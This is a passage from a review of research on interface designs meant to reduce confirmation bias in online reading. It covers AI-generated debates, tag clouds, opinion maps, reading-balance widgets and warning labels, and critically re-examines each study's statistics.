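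The test may have hidden an effect. Six of the ten arguments had appeared, so someone could score 60 percent by answering "yes" every time without reading anything, and the average participant barely beat that. People were right about 82.5 percent of the arguments that had appeared and only 42.6 percent of those that had not. Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues suggest counting only the arguments that appeared, but then always answering "yes" would earn a perfect score. Subtracting false recognitions from correct ones would be safer.

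The page was also easy to follow. It had only 18 contributions, all of which had passed quality checks, and participants had no time limit. They spent about three and a half minutes on average, and 81 percent wrote a contribution of their own. Such readers may not need a summary. A summary might help more in a thread of several hundred angry comments, where the problem that motivated the study arises.

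On a seven-point scale, people shown a summary weakened their initial view by 0.9 to 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.6 points for people without one. But the researchers had not planned to test this difference and reported it only as an idea for later work. A summary with three arguments on each side may also move people toward the middle of the scale without improving their judgment.

Of the people shown a sentence tailored to them, 88 percent clicked to see the full summary, compared with 84 percent of those shown a random persuasive sentence. In groups of about 50, that is a difference of roughly two people. To tailor the sentences, a site would have to collect a psychological profile of every user.

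### Two columns compared with a generated debate

By 2024, a page that sorts arguments into two columns was familiar enough for researchers to use as a baseline when testing a newer design. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2025) compared such a page with a debate written by a language model.

The two-column page was ArgumentSearch, a search engine that finds articles on the open web, extracts short passages from them and sorts these into side-by-side "pro" and "con" columns. In the other system, the language model GPT-4 played characters, such as a teacher or a small-business owner, who took turns giving their views. Readers could choose, edit and replace the characters.

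Forty people aged 18 to 34 at a university in Texas explored eight topics, four with each system, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Shi and colleagues analyzed data from 39 of them and calculated the share of reading attention that went to opposing content, where 0.5 is an even split. The average was 0.54 with the two columns and 0.52 with the generated debate. The difference is not significant, and it slightly favors the two columns.

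Participants' beliefs also changed by similar amounts with the two systems. The researchers multiplied each step away from a participant's first position by that person's average confidence, so one step at middling confidence counts as 3 points. The average was 0.47 for the two columns and 0.40 for the debate, and the typical participant in both groups didn't move at all. Since no group used an ordinary search page, the study can't show whether either system works better than one.

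The attention figures make the generated debate look more balanced than it was, because the researchers adjusted them for the number of characters on each side. If a reader picks three characters who agree with her and two who don't, and spends the same time reading each, the adjusted share is 0.5, although she has spent 60 percent of her time on her own side. Participants did choose, on average, nearly one fewer opposing character than agreeing ones. The researchers also left out cases in which someone had looked at only one side. Participants still showed selection bias when choosing characters, a choice the two-column page doesn't offer.

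Attention is also hard to interpret because the texts differ so much. Participants described the web passages as more trustworthy but also as dense and full of jargon, and people look longer at text they find difficult. More time on an opposing passage could mean interest, effort or confusion. The study didn't measure whether participants evaluated the passages fairly, and none of these would show that they did.

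Generated debates have done better in a different kind of test, where the claims had right answers and researchers could score people's accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single AI adviser. But a page with both sides in two columns would have been harder to beat than a single adviser.

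Shi and colleagues' most favourable result for the debate concerns people prone to confirmation bias. A questionnaire sorted participants into three levels of this tendency. With the two columns, people with a stronger tendency gave less attention to opposing content. In the debate this pattern almost disappeared, which the researchers call a buffering effect. The effect did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.085 for the time people spent looking and p = 0.15 for the number of times their eyes settled on the text).

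The size of the effect is modest too. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3, which fits the averages in the paper, the statistical model predicts these shares of looking time for opposing content:

| Tendency towards bias | Two columns | Generated debate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.52 |

On these figures, the debate evened out the differences between readers mostly because less biased readers paid less attention to opposing views than they did with the two columns. The most biased readers' attention to opposing views rose by about one percentage point.

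## Tag clouds that show what experts write about

A tag cloud shows only keywords, called tags, whereas the debate pages in the previous section show the arguments themselves. Writers or readers attach tags to each page, and the site counts them and displays the more frequently used tags in larger fonts. Clicking on a tag brings up the pages that carry it. Blogs and bookmarking sites such as WordPress and del.icio.us have used tag clouds as menus.

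Suppose a man wants to advise a friend with depression and visits a site where psychiatrists tag the articles. He expects to read about talking therapies, but the largest tags are drug names. He may conclude that drugs matter more than he thought, or he may click on the large words because they catch his eye. Either way, he may read articles he would otherwise have skipped.

Researchers can change a tag cloud's font sizes without changing the articles, which lets them measure the effect of apparent popularity. A large tag shows that experts often write about a treatment, but not that they recommend it.

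### Font size with no text behind it

Held and Cress (2010), in *Using the Social of Tagging*, tested this signal on a topic few people know anything about, wine from the country of Georgia. Their 531 online participants first looked at a list of five Georgian wines. The number from the region of Kakheti varied from zero to four, so some participants had more reason than others to associate Kakheti with Georgian wine. Everyone then saw tag clouds of wine regions and clicked the tag that seemed most likely to lead to a typical Georgian wine. The tag for another region, Imereti, was the same size as Kakheti's or up to twice as large.

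The size of the Imereti tag influenced where people clicked and which region they associated with Georgian wine. Held and Cress measured the association by asking which of the two regions participants would choose if they had to buy a typical bottle. Clicking on a tag opened no page, so participants could learn only from the clouds. They believed the tags came from online wine communities and retailers, but the researchers had set the sizes.

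An impression formed during 30 seconds with a wine list is probably easy to change. Beliefs about health are a harder test, because people arrive with them and may have held them for years.

### Fourteen tags about depression

In *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search*, Schweiger, Oeberst and Cress (2014) used the common belief that psychotherapy works better than drugs for depression. They cite research that finds the two about equally effective, so they could treat a preference for psychotherapy as an error, unlike a preference for or against school uniforms.

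The experiment ran online, with 174 participants who were mostly students and on average 24 years old:

1. Participants rated how effective they thought five kinds of psychotherapy and five kinds of drug were, from 1 to 7.
2. They read two short blog posts by supposed experts. One group's posts praised psychotherapy and the other group's praised drugs, with the same reasoning in both versions.
3. They learned that experts had supplied the tags in the cloud, and that a larger tag was one that more experts had used.
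4. They searched for at least five minutes for information that could help a friend with severe depression.
5. They rated the treatments again and recommended one to the friend.

Each cloud had 14 tags, five for psychotherapy, five for drugs and four for neutral topics such as prejudice and media coverage. The psychotherapy tags were larger in the "therapy cloud", the drug tags were larger in the "drug cloud", and all tags were the same size in the "balanced cloud". The study had six groups, one for each combination of the two sets of blog posts and the three clouds.

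Each tag led to three posts of about 77 words. Schweiger and colleagues invented the treatment posts in matched pairs, one on psychotherapy and one on drugs, with the same main arguments. In a pilot study, 32 people found the two posts in each pair equally persuasive. Every post reported that its treatment worked. Someone who read all 30 would have found equal support for both treatments, but no post compared them.

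### What the clouds changed

Before the search, participants rated psychotherapy 4.53 on average and drugs 2.73, a large difference (d = 0.81). They also opened more posts about psychotherapy (7.02 on average) than about drugs (4.21), which gives a selection score of about 0.63. The preference was smaller for tags, at 4.66 for psychotherapy and 3.87 for drugs, a score of about 0.55.

The cloud affected which tags and posts people chose. It accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how strongly people favoured psychotherapy tags (partial eta squared = 0.112), about 7 percent for posts (0.072) and about 9 percent for the final efficacy ratings (0.092). All three are medium effects by Cohen's benchmarks. People who saw the drug cloud showed no significant preference for psychotherapy on any of the three measures.

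The expert blog posts that participants read before the search had less effect. People who had read the posts praising drugs later opened relatively more drug posts, but the effect was small (0.025). The expert posts did not significantly affect tag choice or efficacy ratings.

Schweiger and colleagues conclude that expert opinion works better when implied by a tag cloud than when stated in a blog post. But the comparison favours the cloud, because participants had finished the blog posts before they started searching, whereas the cloud stayed on the screen throughout and was the only way to reach other posts. A fairer comparison would show a balanced cloud next to a sentence saying that experts consider both treatments about equally effective.

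The paper is also inconsistent about the sizes of the two blog-post groups. According to the abstract, 93 people read the posts praising drugs and 81 read the posts praising psychotherapy, but the methods section swaps these numbers. The public data record for *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search* matches the abstract. The methods section is more likely to be right, because it better fits the statistical tests later in the paper, which imply that 34 people with the drug cloud had read about psychotherapy and 26 about drugs. The groups are similar enough in size that the mistake doesn't affect the conclusions.

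Neither the cloud nor the blog posts changed which treatment people recommended to the friend, and most recommended psychotherapy. The cloud may have changed only superficial judgments. A more charitable explanation is that people based their recommendations on concerns the posts didn't cover, since the posts dealt only with whether the treatments worked. Some participants wrote that antidepressants have side effects or are addictive, and others that depression has causes in a person's life that drugs don't address. Someone who comes to believe that two treatments work equally well still has a good reason to recommend the one with fewer side effects.

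### Ratings that depended on clicks

The effect on efficacy ratings would be the most important of the three, because it suggests that the cloud changed how people judged the treatments as well as what they opened. But Schweiger and colleagues' scoring method makes these two changes hard to separate. They subtracted the sum of the drug ratings from the sum of the psychotherapy ratings, leaving out any treatment whose tag a person had not clicked. For the final ratings, they counted only treatments the person had viewed for at least ten seconds.

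A participant who viewed four kinds of psychotherapy and two kinds of drug, and rated every treatment 5, would have rating sums of 20 and 10. She would appear to favour psychotherapy by 10 points although she rated all the treatments the same. If she had viewed three of each, her score would be 0. A tag cloud that changed only which treatments she clicked on would therefore appear to have changed her judgment. Averaging the ratings would avoid this problem, but the paper describes sums.

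The drug ratings from before the search had an average of 2.73 and a standard deviation of 2.41, which suggests a similar problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, a spread that wide around so low an average requires most people to be near one end or the other. That is unlikely, especially as "I don't know" counted as 4. The figures would make more sense if the researchers scored treatments that people never opened as zero, though the paper doesn't report that they did.

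Later studies with simpler ratings also found the preference for psychotherapy, so it is well established, but the tag cloud's effect on ratings is less certain.

### The drug cloud compared with the balanced one

A designer who wants to know whether a challenging cloud is worth building should compare it with a neutral one. The paper's abstract presents the drug cloud as better than both of the others. However, the effect sizes in the paper compare the therapy cloud with each of the other two, and there is no direct test of the drug cloud against the balanced one. Subtracting one effect size from the other gives a rough estimate:

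| Measure of preference for psychotherapy | Therapy cloud against balanced (d) | Therapy cloud against drug cloud (d) | Implied difference, balanced against drug cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags chosen | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Posts opened | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Efficacy ratings | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

With 57 and 61 people in the two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The implied difference is well below that for posts and about equal to it for tags. Only the difference in ratings clearly exceeds it, and the ratings have the scoring problem. The drug cloud probably shifts choices further than the balanced cloud, since the results rise steadily from one cloud to the next, but more than half of the gap for tags and posts comes from no longer enlarging the psychotherapy tags.

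The wording of the tags also complicates the comparison. Schweiger's dissertation, *Confirmation Bias in Information Search with Social Tags* (2019), points out that the drug tags, which included "MAO inhibitors" and "tetracyclic antidepressants", were further from everyday language than the psychotherapy tags, which included "psychoanalysis" and "cognitive therapy". It also notes that the tags did not appear in random positions. Some people may have clicked on psychotherapy tags because they recognised the words, so part of what looks like confirmation bias may be familiarity. Plainer names for the drugs might have reduced the apparent bias without any change in font size.

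More awkwardly, the cloud that led people to read most evenly about the two treatments was not the most accurate one. If both treatments work about equally well and experts write about them equally often, an accurate cloud has tags of equal size. The drug cloud offset people's preference for psychotherapy by exaggerating the popularity of drugs. Someone with no preference would presumably have read too much about drugs.

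### Confidence, credibility and a more representative sample

The journal's page for *Confirmation Bias in Web-Based Search* lists 27 later works that cite the 2014 study. Only two mention social tags in their titles, and both are by Schweiger and Cress. The evidence on how tag clouds affect confirmation bias therefore comes largely from one research group, one topic and one set of tags.

In the first follow-up, *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags*, Schweiger and Cress (2019) gave all 125 participants the drug cloud and varied two other factors. Before the search, participants spent five minutes recalling times when they had felt either confident or doubtful about their own thoughts. This was meant to make them more or less sure of the arguments about depression treatments they had just written down. During the search, a banner attributed the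 tags to either an association of experts or a student forum.

When the banner attributed the tags to students, people chose more tags for treatments they already viewed favourably, but their earlier attitudes made no detectable difference when it attributed the tags to experts. Confident participants opened more posts about treatments they favoured and later rated those treatments higher, even after the researchers accounted for earlier ratings and the number of posts they had read. Among doubtful participants, the pattern for ratings was slightly reversed.

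These effects were small, each adding about one percent or less to the variation the statistical model explained. The measure of attitude was also weak. Schweiger and Cress counted each person's arguments for and against a treatment, and this count correlated only weakly with the efficacy ratings (0.18 for drugs and 0.06 for psychotherapy). Since everyone saw the same cloud, the experiment can't show that the cloud reduced bias. It shows only the conditions under which earlier attitudes still influenced people using it.

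In the second follow-up, *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, Schweiger and Cress (2019) analysed 226 people aged 18 to 60 from a sample chosen to match Germany's online population in age and gender. Half saw the therapy cloud and half the drug cloud. The researchers again varied confidence and the credibility of the taggers, which made eight groups.

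Font size still changed what people selected. The coefficients in the paper imply these shares for a person with average attitudes:

| | Therapy cloud | Drug cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen treatment tags that were for drugs | 40% | 51% |
| Share of opened treatment posts that were about drugs | 32% | 42% |

When the drug tags were larger, people chose drug and psychotherapy tags almost equally often but still opened more posts about psychotherapy. They followed the large tags to the drug pages, then read less there. Someone who measured only clicks on tags would wrongly conclude that the bias had gone.

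Font size had no detectable effect on the efficacy ratings. Before the search, people rated psychotherapy 0.63 points higher than drugs. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.70 with the therapy cloud and 0.65 with the drug cloud. This difference is tiny, but the margin of error includes a true effect of up to about 0.3 points in the intended direction.

This result differs from the one in 2014, possibly because the samples or the scoring differed. In this study, everyone rated both treatments on the same statements regardless of what they had clicked, so a change in selection could not be mistaken for a change in judgment. Schweiger argues in the dissertation that font size did influence ratings here, but indirectly, through the tags people chose. But the researchers didn't control the link between clicks and ratings, and people who were already coming to favor drugs may have clicked on more drug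 tags. The overall difference between the two clouds is better evidence, and it was close to zero.

The attempts to vary confidence and credibility both failed. People who had recalled feeling confident were no surer of their arguments than people who had recalled feeling doubtful. Taggers presented as experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists received an average credibility rating of 4.87, while those presented as first-semester students received 5.16. Schweiger and Cress suggest that the banners may have been too subtle.

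The researchers instead compared people who reported more or less confidence. The less confident people's attitudes guided which posts they opened, the opposite of the result in the student sample. Schweiger proposes that the students wanted accurate information while the general public was defending its views, since doubt should make a defensive person keener on agreeable material. That may be right, but the researchers changed people's confidence in the student sample and only measured it in the representative one, where confident people may also have differed in knowledge or interest.

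### Reflection, or following the crowd

A tag cloud could reduce bias by making people think. The man looking for advice might see the large drug tags, wonder why experts write so much about drugs, and read those articles with an open mind. Or he might click on the large tags without thinking about why they are large.

The experiments fit the second description better. In 2014, the therapy cloud increased the preference for psychotherapy and the drug cloud reduced it. If tag clouds made people examine their beliefs, they should encourage people to look at the other side whichever tags are large. Instead, people moved towards whatever the large tags emphasised, including what they already believed. In the terms of the first section, a tag cloud is mostly an automatic nudge. Schweiger and Cress similarly warn that large tags attract attention automatically and may leave less room for deliberate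 choice.

A person who knows little about depression still has good reason to start with the large tags, because they show what experts write about most. This means relying on the judgment of others, as a tourist might when choosing a restaurant full of local people, and it can be sensible even without weighing any arguments.

It is less clear that people were relying on experts in particular. In the representative sample, font size influenced tag choice even though people did not find the experts more credible than the students. Schweiger and Cress also found no sign that combinations of font size, attitude, confidence and perceived credibility predicted tag choice better than each factor did separately. In the student sample, people relied less on their earlier attitudes when experts had supplied the tags, which is some evidence that expertise mattered. But that experiment didn't vary font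 size, so it can't show whether large tags are more persuasive when they come from experts.

No study in this series separated the effect of a tag's popularity from that of its visual prominence. A study could do this by telling some participants that the font sizes are random. If they still clicked on the large tags as often as everyone else, the effect would come from visual prominence rather than beliefs about experts, but if the effect disappeared, people must have been treating size as information. It would also help to ask participants afterwards to explain the best argument for the treatment they had doubted, because a person can open an article without taking in its reasoning.

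### When the popular tags are wrong

In all of these experiments, researchers made up the tag clouds that changed people's choices. The posts about depression had not been tagged by psychiatrists, and no wine community had preferred Imereti. The experiments therefore show that a tag cloud can counter a bias, but also that a false one can steer people. Schweiger and colleagues acknowledge this risk and write that a cloud can correct a bias only if its tags and posts are unbiased. They recommend having people with expertise supply both.

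The counts aren't informative just because they come from experts' writing. Experts may write often about a treatment because it is new, controversial or well funded, or because it has caused problems. A cloud of medical articles would show a large tag for a drug that doctors often warned each other about. Tags that include a judgment, such as "effective" or "withdrawn", would help, but the experiments used only treatment names.

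Tag sizes are also easy to manipulate if a site counts posts. Suppose experts have written 50 posts about each of two treatments, so the tags are the same size. If the drug company that sells one of the treatments adds 50 posts about it, the count doubles and the site enlarges the tag. Counting each author only once would prevent this, but a group of authors working together could still enlarge a tag.

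Errors may also grow without anyone cheating. Readers can add tags on many tagging sites, and Held and Cress cite research in which users adapted their tags to those already in the system. A tag that is large by accident attracts readers, and it grows larger when some of them use it for other pages. Early mistakes could then look like a consensus. The experiments used fixed clouds, so they don't show how fast this would happen.

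Readers can't be expected to notice an error in the cloud, because only those who already know which treatments experts favour could check it, and they don't need it. The banners gave little protection either, since participants in the representative sample did not find experts more credible than first-semester students. Participants in the student sample did, but they responded to the less credible source by relying more on their earlier attitudes, the tendency the cloud was meant to counter.

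## Opinion maps and displays of one's own reading

Tag clouds show how often people write about something, but not what they think of it. An opinion map draws each person or comment as a point, so that readers can see where others stand before they choose what to read. This could correct mistaken ideas about what other people think. A display of one's own reading shows how one-sided it has been, and could correct a reader's mistaken idea of their own habits.

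### How ratings become a map

Goldberg, Bitton and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion space*, replaced the usual list of comments with a map:

1. Each user rates a few statements on political issues.
2. Software turns the ratings into a position on a plane, where people with similar ratings end up close together.
3. The user's comment on a discussion question appears as a dot at that position.
4. The user clicks on other dots, then reads and rates the comments.
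5. The site highlights the comments that people with a range of perspectives found most insightful.

With only two statements, the second step would be easy, because one rating could set the horizontal position and the other the vertical. With more statements, the software has to reduce each person's ratings to two coordinates, which is called dimension reduction. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which people's ratings differ most and makes it the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference.

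Suppose six people rate three proposals for schools from −2 to +2:

| Person | Uniforms | Phone ban | Later start | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | −2 |
| Cara | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2.8 | 2 |
| Dev | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2.8 | −2 |
| Eva | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most people in this example who like uniforms also like the phone ban, so the method combines those two ratings into one axis. It adds them and divides by √2, which keeps distances to scale. The rating for a later start becomes the vertical axis.

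The squared ratings add up to 52 and the squared positions on the map add up to 48, so the map keeps about 92 percent of the variation. The missing 8 percent is the disagreement between Eva and Finn. They disagree with each other on uniforms and phones, but the map puts them at the same point in the middle, so a reader would take them for moderates who agree.

### More engagement, but no wider reading

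In a controlled study, Goldberg and colleagues compared the map with a chronological list. People who used the map were more engaged, and they agreed more with the comments they read and respected them more. But the comments they read were similarly diverse with both. *StarryThoughts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) adds that users of Opinion Space perceived the opinions as more diverse. A map may therefore make people feel they have read widely when they haven't.

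Higher ratings don't necessarily mean less evaluation bias either. If Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, rates every article one point higher, the gap between her ratings for the two sides stays the same. Part of the increase may also come from which comments people read, since Opinion Space highlighted insightful ones and the list ordered them by time. Highlighting the same comments in the list would have made the comparison fairer.

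Later work on such maps has been discouraging. Faridani, Hartmann and colleagues (2011) added a recommendation tool called the Diversity Donut to Opinion Space, but found no statistical advantage over other ways of recommending comments. *Visualizing opinion space in voting advice applications* (2025) tested a map with 382 people in the Netherlands, on a website that compares voters' opinions with those of political parties. The researchers found no evidence that the map affected vote choice. People who used it knew less about politics afterwards than people who used the site's traditional design, and they found the map harder to interpret. The version with the map also let people adjust their answers, so the map may not be the only cause of these differences.

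The axes probably make these maps harder to read. In the school example, the horizontal axis means "uniforms plus phone ban", and an axis that combines 30 statements may have no simple meaning.

### StarryThoughts and the opinions behind the dots

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by mapping one question at a time. In StarryThoughts, each dot is an opinion, and its horizontal position shows how strongly the author supports or opposes a proposal. The vertical position is random, so that social groups don't appear to occupy separate regions. Clicking a dot shows the opinion and its author's age group, gender, occupation and political leaning.

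Users first guess which groups will support the proposal, then filter the map to check. The site also makes some dots glow to recommend opinions worded differently from the one the user is reading, including some on the user's own side.

In the main study, 50 people, mostly young and from South Korean universities, explored opinions on raising the retirement age and on classifying game addiction as a disorder:

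| Measure | Retirement age | Game addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opinions read that matched the reader's stance | 65% | 55% |
| Average confidence in own opinion, out of 7 | 4.18 before, 5.00 after | 4.38 before, 5.02 after |
| People with a strong opinion, out of 50 | 10 before, 6 after | 13 before, 8 after |
| Average respect for people who disagree, out of 7 | 5.60 before, 5.70 after | 5.47 before, 5.58 after |

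The shares in the first row come from the 41 people whose activity logs survived. The 65 percent figure may exaggerate selection bias, because 35 of the 50 participants supported later retirement, and most of the dots may have represented that view too.

The increases in confidence were statistically significant, but the increases in respect were not. Fewer people held strong opinions afterwards, though without a comparison group, this may just reflect the usual drift from extreme answers to milder ones.

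In the most encouraging result, the average number of reasons that 20 supporters of later retirement could list against it rose from 1.35 to 2.65. This score couldn't fall, because the evaluators assumed that nobody had forgotten a reason and counted only new ones. Learning one more argument for the other side is still a gain, and it can happen without any attitude change.

Participants gave different explanations for their greater confidence. One had expected to be in a small minority and felt more reasonable after seeing how many others agreed. This participant had not weighed the other side's arguments. Another, from a separate group of six interviewees, read the opposing opinions and found them shallow.

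### Balancer's tightrope walker

Many people think they should read both sides but don't realise how lopsided their reading is. *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget* (Munson, Lee and Resnick, 2013) describes Balancer, a browser extension built to show them. In the University of Washington's *Browser plugin helps people balance their political news reading habits* (2012), Munson says he was a bit surprised himself when he used it.

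Balancer gives each listed news site a score from −1 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). It averages the scores of all the pages a person visits and converts the result to a scale from 1 to 11, with 6 as neutral. A small tightrope walker in the browser window leans further as the average moves away from 6. Readers whose average is below 5 or above 7 also get recommendations for neutral or opposing sites.

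An earlier version tracked only stories that people opened from the link-sharing sites Digg and Reddit. Of the 178 people who installed it, only six read enough stories to complete the experiment. The second version tracked visits to all the listed sites, and 990 people had completed its opening questionnaire by November 2012. Some saw their feedback immediately, while a control group saw a countdown and had to wait 28 days. Munson and colleagues compared each person's visits in the 28 days before and after installation:

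| Reading before installation | Change without feedback | Change with feedback | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.015 |
| Balanced | +0.16 | −0.02 | 0.218 |
| Right-leaning | +0.83 | +0.99 | 0.67 |

Right-leaning readers who received feedback moved almost a full point towards the centre, but those in the control group moved nearly as far without it, so feedback can explain little of the shift. The effect of feedback was statistically significant only among left-leaning readers, at 0.13 points (d of about 0.19, just below Cohen's benchmark for a small effect). Most people changed very little.

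For the median left-leaning reader, who made 187 visits in four weeks, 0.13 points equals about one extra visit a week to a strongly conservative site, or five extra visits a week to neutral sites. The paper's abstract gives ranges of one to two and five to ten visits. The upper ends match the estimates for right-leaning readers, but the difference for those readers could easily be due to chance.

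Visits to neutral pages move a reader's average closer to neutral. The median left-leaning reader started at 7.30, or 1.30 points from neutral. Adding 20 neutral visits to the original 187 reduces that distance to 1.30 × 187 ÷ 207 = 1.17. A reader can therefore steady the tightrope walker without opening any opposing pages. Balancer measured only visits, so the experiment doesn't show whether people judged the other side more fairly or changed their minds.

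The walker may not have caused the shift, since the same readers also received recommendations. Two later studies have the same problem. *Burst your bubble* (2018) combined visual hints with recommendations and reported that people became more aware of their own stance and of which opinions they tended to select. *Bridging the Divide* (2023) showed 14 people a picture of their own path through tweets on gun control and immigration, alongside suggestions from the other side. The participants gradually became more aware of opposing views, but either feature could explain this.

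### A map that marks what someone has read

An opinion map can also display the reader's own progress. *CommSense* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for hotel reviews. Comments with similar meanings sit close together in hexagons of up to 15 comments, coloured by whether they are positive, negative or neutral. As someone reads, the software gradually masks the hexagons, leaving the unread areas visible.

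A reminder appears when the share of positive or negative comments among those a reader has marked as useful differs by more than 0.20 from the share in the full set. For example, if 60 percent of all comments on a topic are positive but only one of the five marked comments is, the difference is 0.40 and the reminder appears.

CommSense encourages readers to match their reading to the mix of comments that guests wrote, whereas the second window for investors pushes everyone towards an even split.

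In a study with 24 people, half used CommSense and half used an ordinary comment page with simple filters. Leaving out neutral comments, 60 percent of the comments in the full set of guest reviews were positive (1.47 for every negative one), compared with 59 percent of those CommSense users read (1.44) and 53 percent of those the others read (1.13). The people with the ordinary page therefore read a larger share of complaints than guests had written, although their mix was closer to an even split.

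The study didn't test confirmation bias directly, because participants had no earlier opinion of the hotel to defend. CommSense also paired opposing comments and used a language model to sort keywords into topics and write summaries for its reminders, so the map alone may not explain the better match with the full set.

### Portraits that start with shared interests

Being told that one's reading is lopsided can feel like criticism. Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Baeza-Yates (2016), in *Data Portraits and Intermediary Topics*, tried a gentler approach with Twitter users in Chile. Each person saw a "data portrait", a cloud of the words they used most on Twitter with a timeline of their activity, above a list of accounts to follow. The aim was to recommend people with distant political views who shared another interest, such as a type of music or food, so that politics would not be the first thing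 they noticed about each other.

*Finding Intermediary Topics Between People of Opposing Views* (2015) explored shared interests in a case study of tweets about abortion in Chile. Abortion was then illegal there, although 63 percent of the population favoured legalising it in 2013.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues randomly assigned 129 people to see recommended accounts in an ordinary list or in clusters of circles. The accounts were either the most similar ones or ones chosen by the shared-interest method. With the other factors held constant, people clicked on recommendations about 12 times as often with the circles. But this comparison greatly favours the circles, because people had to click on a circle before any account appeared and the researchers counted those clicks, while the list showed the accounts immediately.

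Accounts recommended by the shared-interest method received about a third as many clicks as the most similar accounts, perhaps because a profile picture or description often revealed a person's politics anyway. People were also less likely to follow the accounts it recommended, though only seven of the 129 people followed anyone.

Another doubt is that the paper's scoring formula favours people whose posts cover similar topics overall, whereas the text describes a search for people who are further apart. This may be a misprint, but if the software used the formula as printed, the experiment didn't test the intended idea.

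Graells-Garrido and colleagues still conclude that circles and shared interests together helped politically interested users explore without bias. These users spent longer on the page, but time on the page doesn't show whose profiles they looked at.

### What a picture adds to a sentence

A sentence such as "58 of the 70 political pages you visited this week leaned left" is more precise than a drawing of a leaning tightrope walker, names the direction, and needs no explanation. But the walker stays in view while someone browses, and some people may enjoy keeping him upright as a game.

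An opinion map can show more than a sentence easily could. Its masked hexagons show which areas are still unread and give the reader somewhere to click, while "You have read 40 of 574 comments" leaves out what the other 534 are about. None of these studies gave one group a picture and another group the same facts in words, so it is unknown whether the map's extra information reduces bias.

### When the minority is right

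Suppose 40 guests comment on a hotel's rooms, and four correctly report bedbugs while the rest are happy. The summary "Ninety percent of guests liked the rooms" would hide the problem. On a map, the four complaints might form a separate hexagon in a different colour, which a careful reader could find quickly. But if the software groups them with other comments, they may disappear. Ouyang and colleagues warn that their map can underrepresent minority views.

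The reminder could even work against a sensible reader. If someone marks the four bedbug reports and one happy comment as useful, 80 percent of their selection is negative, compared with 10 percent of all comments. CommSense would then suggest looking at more positive comments, although the reader has already found the comments that matter.

On political questions, a crowd of dots on one side of an opinion map can make that side look right. Bitton (2009), in *A spatial model for collaborative filtering of comments in an online discussion*, proposed correcting for this in Opinion Space by giving more weight to praise from people who tend to disagree with the comment's author. If praise from an opponent counted five times as much as praise from an ally, a minority comment liked by 10 opponents would outrank a majority comment liked by 40 allies.

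This helps only if opponents open the comment and find it convincing, so a correct view could still get little attention if its evidence is hard to follow. According to Gordy Slack, Goldberg made popularity fade over time to help newer comments, because older ones had had longer to grow into large dots that attract more readers.

Drawing attention to minority views can mislead users about how common those views are. Two interviewees who used StarryThoughts worried that its recommendations didn't represent what each group thought. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that treating every opinion equally could give users a distorted picture of public opinion. A map should therefore keep the number of dots accurate, use highlighting only to suggest what to read, and explain the difference to users.

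### When two camps look too far apart

Dimension reduction can exaggerate a divide even when every rating is accurate. Suppose the six people in the school example also rate 20 proposals on which they all agree, such as clean drinking water and safe buildings. Principal component analysis uses only differences from the average, so the ratings of these 20 proposals don't change the map. Ana and Dev still appear in opposite corners, although they now agree on 20 of 23 proposals.

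Scaling can add to the problem. If everyone's ratings were half as strong, the points should be half as far apart, but software that stretches the map to fill the screen would draw the same picture. StarryThoughts avoids this with a fixed scale from strong opposition to strong support. But because it shows one disputed question at a time, it also leaves out what people agree on.

Showing people an exaggerated divide could make it real. In experiments with charts of simulated polls, people's attitudes moved towards those of the groups they saw, which can push parties apart when a chart shows them separately. Some StarryThoughts users also grew more hostile when the map confirmed their expectations. One had predicted almost exactly which groups would support and oppose the gaming proposal, and said they nearly got angry with the supporters. Kim and colleagues deliberately avoided the most divisive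 issues, so the reaction might be stronger on a topic such as gender conflict.

In this case, a sentence such as "These two groups agree on 20 of 23 proposals" works better than the map because it gives readers the information that the map leaves out. A designer could print it next to the map.

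## Warning labels on agreeable search results, with and without hiding them

A warning label applies to a single search result while the reader is deciding whether to open it, whereas Balancer and the opinion maps describe a person's reading as a whole. In the design that Alisa Rieger and her co-authors tested, results that agree with the reader's opinion carry a notice that they may reinforce it. In one version, a cover also hides each of these results until the reader clicks a button. Both the label and the cover come from efforts to stop false stories from spreading on social media.

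### Warnings on false stories

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) review research on labels shown with false posts. They conclude that the labels reduce, among supporters of different parties, both belief in misinformation and its spread. The size of the effect depends on the label's design and on the content. The labels work even with people who distrust fact-checkers, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

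*Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) says the effectiveness of misinformation warnings is contested, partly because researchers have no standard way to measure it. Many studies count clicks or shares, but someone who decides not to share a labelled post may still believe it.

Labels can also have side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, lists several from earlier research. When some posts carry labels, people trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume those have been checked, which researchers call the implied truth effect. A label can also make an accurate post less credible. On Twitter, labels overall made no difference to how people interacted with posts, although well-explained ones could reduce interaction.

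### Warnings that people have to click through

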